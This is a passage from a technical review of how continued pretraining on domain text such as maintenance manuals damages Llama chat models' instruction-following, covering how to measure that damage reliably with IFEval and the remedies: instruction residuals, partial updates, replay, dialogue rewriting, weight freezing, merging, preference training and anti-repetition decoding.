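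Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. For IFEval at 75%, that is again 1.9 points. A standard power calculation with this figure gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop at the usual 5% significance level:

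| Real drop (points) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 590 |
| 3 | about 1,630 |
| 2 | about 3,680 |

IFEval alone is thus barely large enough to detect a 5-point drop. The team could add its own checkable requests, such as three-bullet summaries of manual pages, or use rewritten IFEval prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) created variants by rephrasing prompts and changing their constraints. One model scored 92.1% on IFEval but 71.0% when it had to pass all ten versions of a prompt. Results for variants of the same prompt are not independent, nor are results for several instructions within a prompt. Miller found that ignoring this grouping can make a standard error look less than a third of its true size. The Python library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this.

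Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces the variance of the score. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves it. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being measured. A sensible plan is to generate one greedy answer and four sampled answers per prompt, and to score the two methods separately. Testing the untouched model and four checkpoints from each of the three runs would then produce about 35,000 IFEval answers.

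These standard errors don't cover chance differences between training runs. Wang also notes that a smooth curve across checkpoints can mislead, because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions and any chance error from the choice of questions is shared across them. Repeating the random and SLM runs with two or three seeds would help show how much results vary between runs. A team that can't do this should treat a difference of a few points between the two as provisional.

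*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds two useful checks. The first is a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same untouched chat model. If the procedure reports a clear difference between them, the procedure is faulty. The second is to fix in advance how small a change must be to count as no change, because a non-significant result doesn't show that a model is undamaged. With one answer to each IFEval prompt and a paired standard error of 1.9 points, an observed difference of zero has a 90% confidence interval of about ±3.1 points, which can't rule out a 3-point drop.

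### Real damage and false alarms

Some faults in the test look exactly like damage to the model:

| Apparent damage | Possible fault in the test | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless or repetitive text from the start | Missing beginning-of-sequence token | Inspect the exact tokens that the model receives |
| Replies that ignore the request | Wrong or missing chat template | Use the untouched model's template for every checkpoint |
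| A good answer followed by an invented user question | Software that doesn't recognise the end-of-turn token | Look for the token in the raw output |
| Unfinished answers | Length limit set too low | Generate them again with a higher limit |
| Correct answers marked wrong | A parser that expects another format | Read a random sample of failures |

*Ambient LLMs* describes a case of the first fault. The evaluation software left out the beginning-of-sequence token by default, and Llama-3.1-8B produced degenerate output without it. A team that saw this output only after continued pretraining might easily blame the training.

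Errors in the chat template can change a score by more than the damage under study does. Two studies described earlier reported IFEval scores 38 points apart for the same unmodified Llama 3 8B chat model, probably because they prompted it differently. That gap is three times the drop that Jindal and colleagues measured after continued pretraining on a billion tokens of news.

The correct template doesn't always give the higher score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying the chat template lowered accuracy on 200 mathematics questions for all six models tested. Because either format can score higher, *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, reported the higher of the scores with and without the template. That is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but it could hide a loss of instruction-following, because a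 model that had stopped responding properly to chat prompts could keep its score through plain ones. Each format therefore needs its own comparison with the untouched model. In Fan and Jaggi's models, instruction tuning sharply reduced accuracy with plain prompts, while the better-pretrained models kept their lead in chat format.

Testing the untouched model with the same software catches most faults, but not those introduced when the team saves a trained checkpoint with a different tokenizer, template or list of stop tokens. To catch these, the team can save the untouched model through the training software without training it, then test it again. Its scores should match the original's within sampling error.

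Some measured losses are partly real and partly a product of the test setup. A Llama 3 chat model trained on manuals might end its answers with the end-of-document token instead of the end-of-turn token. The model has changed, but software that accepts either token would still stop at the right place. Similarly, a more lenient parser recovers the correct GSM8K answers that Jindal and colleagues' chat model wrote in the wrong format, but the model is still worse for anyone who needs the right format.

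Answers generated under a longer length limit also need to be checked for repetition. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* allowed 2,048 tokens per IFEval answer. If an answer that failed at 512 tokens finishes properly at 2,048, the original limit was too low for that prompt. If the model keeps repeating the same sentence up to the new limit, the failure reflects damage to the model.

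## How to prevent or repair the damage

If the tests confirm the damage, a team that trained a Llama chat model directly may do best to start again from the base model, continue its pretraining on the domain text, and then add back the changes from instruction tuning.

### Training the base model and restoring the chat weights

Jindal and colleagues subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's and call the difference the instruction residual. They add it to the base model after continued pretraining:

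$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta'_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here θ′ marks the weights after continued pretraining. With two invented weights, the calculation looks like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Original chat model | 1.10 | −0.45 |
| Instruction residual | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Base model after domain training | 1.04 | −0.62 |
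| New chat model | 1.14 | −0.57 |

The addition needs no instruction data and very little computation. Jindal and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B with the same news articles that had damaged the chat model. These are the scores after 1 billion tokens, in percent:

| Test | Original chat model | Chat model trained directly | Base model trained, residual added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, whole prompt) | 35.3 | 22.6 | 37.5 |
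| MMLU | 63.8 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7 | 35.5 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K, lenient | 75.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, strict | 75.0 | 55.4 | 49.5 |
| Average of all tests | 62.9 | 58.0 | 63.1 |

The new model followed instructions at least as well as the original, and its IFEval score was about the same after 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens. The strict GSM8K score did not recover and was lower than the directly trained chat model's at all three token counts, although the lenient score was almost back to normal. On nearly a quarter of the problems, the new model reached the right number but wrote it in the wrong form. The base model had developed the same fault during the news training, and the residual evidently didn't correct it.

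The 3.7-point gain on MMLU is hard to explain. Without news training, the formula returns the original chat model exactly, so the whole gain must come from that training, yet the same training raised the base model's score by only 1.5 points. It is also unknown how much of the news the model retained after the addition.

Training the base model probably helps because it has few chat habits that conflict with the raw text. This should matter even more with SLM. If the model in training and the reference model both start from the base model, chat habits can't produce excess loss, because neither model has any. Lin and colleagues also developed SLM in this setting. Combining SLM with an instruction residual is therefore the most natural way to use SLM for an assistant, but no one appears to have tested this.

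The residual has to fit the base model. Jindal and colleagues found that the Llama 3.1 residual worked well on the Llama 3 base model, with an IFEval score of 37.5%. The Llama 3 residual gave the Llama 3.1 base model only 29.4%, compared with 35.5% for its own chat version. Between two generations of Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters, the transfer added about one point or less. Those chat models scored only 16% and 22% on IFEval, so there was little to transfer, but the 8B results may not hold for the smallest Llama models.

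Jindal and colleagues also added residuals to DocChat, a version of Llama 3 8B that another group had fine-tuned to answer questions about documents. Its IFEval score rose from 20.9% to 32.9% with the Llama 3 residual and to 39.7% with the Llama 3.1 residual. They did not test whether DocChat still answered questions about documents as well as before.

### Adding the domain update at partial strength

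The formula gives the same result in a different order:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + (\theta'_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

In the example, domain training changed the base weights by 0.04 and −0.12, and adding those changes to the chat weights also gives 1.14 and −0.57. Guerra and colleagues describe two earlier methods that use this idea. Chat Vector restores instruction-following by adding the difference between the chat and base weights, while Shadow-FT trains the base model and applies the update to the chat model. The two methods are equivalent when the differences are added at full strength.

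The second form makes it easy to add only part of the domain update, by multiplying it by a factor λ between 0 and 1. Guerra and colleagues trained drilling-report adapters on base models, attached them to the chat versions, and tried ten values of λ. For Llama 3.1 8B, similarity to the reference answers was 63.2% at λ = 1, lower than for the chat model without the adapter, and 68.5% at λ = 0.4. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 68.8% at λ = 1 and 71.9% at λ = 0.3.

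Adapters trained on the base model and then transferred to the chat model also did better than adapters trained directly on the chat model, at every checkpoint and for both models. For Llama, the transferred adapters averaged above the untouched chat model, while the directly trained ones averaged slightly below it even at partial strength.

A simple approximation explains why partial strength can help. For small changes, the domain benefit grows roughly in proportion to λ, while the damage to chat behaviour grows with its square:

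$$\text{net gain} \approx a\lambda - b\lambda^2, \qquad \lambda_{\text{best}} = \frac{a}{2b}$$

If the full update brings 6 points of benefit (a) and 8 points of damage (b), the net loss is 2 points. At λ = 0.375, the benefit is 2.25 points and the damage is 1.13, for a net gain of about 1.1 points.

Trying another strength requires generating new test answers but no retraining. Guerra and colleagues chose the best strength and checkpoint using the test questions, so their reported gains are somewhat overstated. A team copying the method also needs to run IFEval at each strength.

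### Replaying earlier data

Replay mixes older training data into the new text. Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) tested it in *When to Review*, training TinyLlama-Chat and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with CLM on recent Wikipedia edits and code. Up to a fifth of each batch was older text from the same sources, chosen either at random or by spaced repetition, the flashcard method that brings difficult items back sooner.

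The software sets the step at which each example is next due. When the example comes up, its perplexity determines a score from 0 to 5. If the score is below 3, the example is due again at the next step. Otherwise the gap grows. For an example that always scores 4, the gaps are 1, 6, 15, 38 and 95 steps. The software schedules new text in the same way.

These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in percent:

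| Training | Questions on old Wikipedia text | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 57.5 | 53.9 | 77.6 |
| No replay | 43.0 | 51.4 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| Random replay | 46.2 | 50.0 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Spaced replay | 51.6 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 76.7 |

Spaced replay preserved almost everything, while random replay was far worse than no replay on the two reasoning tests. Atreya and colleagues suggest that random replay interfered with reasoning, but they have no direct evidence. MMLU scores differed by only 1.4 points between random replay and no replay, so the model may instead have stopped writing answers in the expected form.

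Each result comes from a single training run, and other figures in the paper suggest that the runs were unstable. With spaced replay, TinyLlama's accuracy on old Wikipedia questions was 49.6% when older text made up 20% of the mixture, but 23.6% at 5% and 23.4% at 35%. With 95% older text it was 27.4%, about half the original model's 54.3%. A reliable benefit would probably vary more smoothly with the share of older text. Replay lengthened training modestly, by 14.7% when spaced and 10.8% when random.

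Neither version replayed conversations, and Atreya and colleagues did not test on IFEval. Replaying conversations should protect a chat model more directly, because it puts replies and end-of-turn tokens back into the loss. Mixing in a little general text doesn't seem to be enough. *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* combined 70 billion tokens of financial filings with 1 billion tokens of general web text. After 20 billion tokens of training, the chat model's scores had still dropped on all four groups of general benchmarks.

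A team can take the conversations from open instruction datasets or generate the replies with the original chat model. *One Byte, One Token* favours the second option. In pilot runs, training a model on its own current, correct answers left its accuracy unchanged, whereas four recipes using answers from elsewhere lowered it by 5 to 14 points. In other pilot runs, a model trained on narrow text and then on ordinary data recovered its earlier behaviour but not its lost abilities, so it seems safer to mix in conversations from the first step. Those pilots did not use Llama models.

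A team using SLM should probably exempt replayed conversations from the token filter. The chat model already predicts its own replies well, so those replies would have little excess loss, and the filter would discard many of the tokens that the team added to preserve instruction-following.

### Rewriting domain text as dialogue

A team can also avoid training on raw text. Zhang and colleagues turn each sentence of a document into a request and a reply, and train only on the reply. In one task, the model fills in a hidden phrase. For a maintenance manual, the request might be to complete "Replace the seal every [masked]", and the reply would be "2,000 hours". In another, the model extracts the subject, verb and object from a sentence, or writes a sentence from them. The method needs only software that parses sentences, not the base model or another language model.

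On RepliQA, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 0.2 after full training on raw text, but between 35.5 and 36.8 after full training on the three dialogue versions. With LoRA, it scored 28.1, 34.3 and 38.6 on the dialogue versions, compared with 37.2 on raw text. Across both models and both question sets, dialogue beat raw text in 19 of 24 comparisons. All five exceptions came from the Llama model with LoRA, so the dialogue format seems most useful when full training on raw text would ruin the model.

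Many of these replies are only a few words long, which could itself harm instruction-following. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, fine-tuning on short answers cut IFEval scores by an average of 45 points. A chat format alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep following instructions, and the mixture should include longer replies.

*Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for more of the rewriting. GPT-4o-mini lists the people, companies and other entities in each document, extracts facts about them, removes duplicates and paraphrases each fact several times. A template then pairs each paraphrase with a request such as "Tell me a fact about [entity]." The method trains the chat model on these pairs together with general instruction data.

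They compared this with training on raw text followed by 10,000 examples of instruction tuning. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were, in percent:

| Test | Untouched | Raw text, then instruction tuning | Knowledge-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented companies | 0.0 | 4.2 | 81.8 |
| Little-known Wikipedia facts | 13.2 | 40.5 | 76.8 |
| News questions, source articles supplied | 70.7 | 66.1 | 80.0 |
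| GSM8K | 77.6 | 65.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.6 | 22.6 | 35.3 |

The large lead on company facts is partly due to the paraphrases, since the raw text stated each fact far fewer times. A stronger baseline, trained on synthetic documents relating the entities to each other, reached 53.5%. Knowledge-Instruct also preserved arithmetic and reasoning much better than training on raw text did, though the paper doesn't report IFEval scores.

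Rewriting loses little information when the text consists mostly of facts. GPT-4o answered 98.4% of the company questions correctly with the full documents and 95.5% with only the extracted facts. Maintenance manuals also contain procedures, diagrams and tables, which may be harder to split into separate facts. The method suits a small collection best, because another model has to process every document several times.

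### Freezing the weights that matter most

For a large collection of raw text, a team can protect part of the model during training. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, pass 500 instruction examples through the chat model before training and score every weight:

$$s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

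X_j contains the values that arrive at input j during those examples. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is often active. The method, source-shielded updates (SSU), groups the weights by input and adds up the scores in each group. It then freezes the half of the groups with the highest totals and trains the rest with CLM.

In their main experiments, the researchers used OLMo 2 chat models, not Llama models. They trained the models on 200 million tokens of each of five languages that were rare in the original training data. The table gives averages for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's.

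| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | Reading comprehension, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 32.6 | 79.6 | 33.4 |
| All weights | 45.6 | 10.4 | 60.8 | 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 66.9 | 24.6 | 72.1 | 31.8 |
| HFT, random matrices frozen | 62.1 | 17.6 | 67.7 | 37.7 |
| GMT, largest gradients only | 52.8 | 12.5 | 63.5 | 38.5 |
| Random half of the groups frozen | 60.8 | 18.0 | 68.3 | 39.4 |
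| SSU | 66.9 | 27.0 | 75.2 | 40.3 |

AdaLoRA preserved IFEval scores as well as SSU, but the model trained with it learned little of the new languages. Freezing a random half of the groups prevented much of the damage, and choosing which half to freeze by importance prevented most of the rest. GMT, which uses the new text to decide which weights to update, preserved chat behaviour worst of the selective methods.

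SSU depends on freezing weights in whole groups. When Yamaguchi and colleagues trained on Igbo, freezing whole groups gave an IFEval score of 67.0%, compared with 45.7% when they froze the most important weights individually. The choice of instruction examples mattered much less. Using the public Alpaca data gave 67.3%, so a Llama team would not need Meta's data. The researchers recommend freezing at least 60% of the groups if keeping existing abilities is the priority, and less than 40% if learning the new language is.

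SSU leaves the output layer trainable, including the weights that produce the end-of-turn token. Those weights might need separate protection in a model that has trouble stopping. Yamaguchi and colleagues found language mixing in 1.0% of answers to English requests with SSU and 16.9% with GMT, but they did not measure repetition. When Li and Lee froze whole layers of a Llama 2 chat model, its answers in Chinese remained highly repetitive, so it would be worth testing whether SSU does better.

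### Merging with the original model

If the team has already trained the chat model, it can average the new weights with the original ones:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

Averaging a trained model's weights with those of its starting checkpoint, with weight α on the starting checkpoint, keeps a fraction 1 − α of the update. This takes little compute, but Harmon and colleagues found that it did not reliably reduce forgetting. They tested it on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and two reasoning models. Even a small share of the starting checkpoint made the coding model worse and one reasoning model much worse. The other reasoning model improved slightly overall but still forgot a moderate amount. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights had moved too far apart for averaging to work.

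The strongest evidence for merging a Llama model comes from the 70-billion-parameter model trained on financial filings. The researchers used TIES, which discards the smallest weight changes and resolves conflicts where models changed a weight in opposite directions. After the merge, the model recovered much of what it had lost on all four groups of general benchmarks. Its perplexity on filings rose slightly but stayed below the original chat model's. Accuracy on one financial classification task fell a little, while accuracy on questions about financial tables improved only after the merge. A company reported these results from an unfinished training run and did not include IFEval.

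Yamaguchi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that merging and transferring updates from a base model largely fail to prevent forgetting, citing earlier work on new languages. Learning a new language may require larger weight changes than learning recent English news, which could explain why Jindal and colleagues had more success. A manual in a language Llama already handles well should be closer to the news case, but the team has to measure this for its own model.

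### Changing the selection rule

SLM offers further options because the team controls which tokens enter the loss. The following three changes are proposals, as we found no published test of them on a Llama chat model.

One option is to use a reference model with chat training, such as a copy of the chat model trained on curated manuals mixed with conversations. This should keep the filter from favouring tokens that weaken the model's tendency to end its answers. But the reference model could also pass on an unwanted answer style, as may have happened in the fine-tuning test by Pang and colleagues.

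The team could also keep every end-of-turn token in the loss, regardless of its excess loss. This would help only if the training data includes replayed conversations, since raw manuals contain no such tokens. The chat model may predict the ends of its own replies so well that the filter would otherwise drop those tokens. Adding end-of-turn tokens to the ends of manuals would be a poor substitute, because it would teach the model to stop after a document rather than after a reply.

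Finally, a higher selection ratio would limit how strongly the filter can concentrate on tokens that conflict with chat habits. Raising the ratio from 60% to 90% lowers the maximum average pressure against the end-of-turn token from 1.67 to 1.11 times its level under CLM. Since CLM also damages chat models, this change can remove only the harm that the filter adds. It would also reduce the filter's benefit for domain learning.

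### Repairing the model with further training

A small amount of renewed instruction tuning, the obvious repair for a damaged chat model, may restore only part of what was lost. Ovadia and colleagues tuned models on 10,000 instruction examples from OpenOrca, a public dataset. A copy of the original chat model that had only this tuning scored 75.6% on GSM8K and 38.2% on MMLU-Pro, about 10 and 16 points more than the model trained on raw text before the same tuning, so training on raw text caused the gaps.

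The repair used a learning rate ten times lower than the training on raw text. A stronger or longer round might have recovered more, but it might also have erased more of the new knowledge. After instruction tuning, the model trained on synthetic documents had less knowledge of the invented companies than before, but was better at answering from a document in the prompt.

Preference training can target repetition directly. The model produces several answers to the same request, and the training makes a clean answer more probable relative to a repetitive one. The team behind *One Byte, One Token* used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a Qwen model that they had converted to read and write single bytes. For each answer y, they calculated

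$$r(y) = \beta\,\frac{\log p_\theta(y) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y)}{|y|}, \qquad L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_{\text{clean}}) - r(y_{\text{bad}}) - \gamma\big)$$

Here |y| is the answer's length, p_old is the probability before this training, σ is the logistic function, and β and γ are constants. The full loss also has a small term that keeps the clean answer probable. Without dividing by |y|, length could dominate the comparison, because the repetitive answers had a median length of 4,918 bytes and the clean ones 634 bytes.

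Three rounds of this training had different side effects:

- DPO alone reduced the share of bad answers from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average output became three times as long.
- When the team first fine-tuned the model on its own short, correct answers and then applied DPO, accuracy was 92.7%.
- A later round left only 0.2% bad answers, largely because the model had almost stopped reasoning before it replied. The team had systematically preferred the shortest clean answers, which often contained no reasoning.

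The team later changed its rule so that the two answers in a pair had similar lengths and amounts of reasoning. It also found that training on too little data can make repetition worse, as happened with a set of only 218 pairs. These results come from an unusual model, and the team kept only the logs of this work. A falling repetition rate could still hide new damage in a Llama model, so a Llama team should measure accuracy, answer length and IFEval after every round.

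### Stopping loops during generation

Decoding rules can suppress loops without training. A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, including line breaks and list markers. N-gram blocking prevents any token sequence of a given length from occurring twice.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, test a more selective rule called DRY. It looks for an earlier passage that matches the most recent tokens and penalises only the token that would continue the match. If the match is n tokens long and n exceeds a threshold L, the rule subtracts the following from that token's score:

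$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\,\beta^{\,n-L}$$

With λ = 1, β = 2 and L = 2, the penalty is 2 for a three-token match and 64 for an eight-token match, so a loop becomes harder to sustain as it continues. Line breaks, colons and similar markers interrupt the matching, so the rule has little effect on formatting.

Across three chat models, including Llama 3.2 3B, DRY reduced the share of steps that continued an earlier sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. An ordinary repetition penalty reduced it to 8.3% and n-gram blocking to 4.3%. On a compressed Llama 3 70B chat model, DRY roughly halved this rate without a measurable loss on MMLU, GSM8K or MT-Bench, a test of conversation. N-gram blocking lowered scores on both MMLU and GSM8K by more than ten points. DRY slowed generation by less than 3%.

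None of these models had gone through continued pretraining on raw text, after which loops may be stronger. DRY also penalizes only exact repetition, so it would largely miss rephrasings of the same answer and list entries repeated under new numbers. It can interfere when the technician wants an exact quotation from a manual in the prompt, because the correct next token continues a sequence already there.

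No decoding rule of this kind restores instruction-following. If the model can't end its answer, preventing it from repeating a sentence may just make it write a different one. The team should therefore turn such rules off when testing for damage, and use them in the finished assistant only to stop the occasional loop that remains.

### Choosing a remedy

Meta publishes the base versions of its Llama models, so most teams in the technician's position can train the base model and add the residual. A team that has tuned its own chat model from a Llama base model can calculate the residual from that chat model, which also preserves its own tuning. The team should try several strengths of the domain update and choose one using both domain questions and IFEval, on data that it doesn't use for the final test. If an exact answer format matters, the team should test that separately, given the strict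 GSM8K results. A short final round of tuning that includes conversations might help with format, but the evidence for such repairs is mixed.

A team without the base model has to protect the chat model during training. For a small set of manuals, the method with the best evidence on Llama models is to rewrite the text as varied requests and replies. For a larger collection, a reasonable plan is to mix in conversations from the start and either use LoRA or freeze the most important weights. The team should keep a copy of the original chat model so it can weaken the update if the damage is too great.

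If neither the original chat weights nor the base model is available, the main option is to tune the damaged model further. It is better to start with instruction data and consider preference training only if repetition persists.
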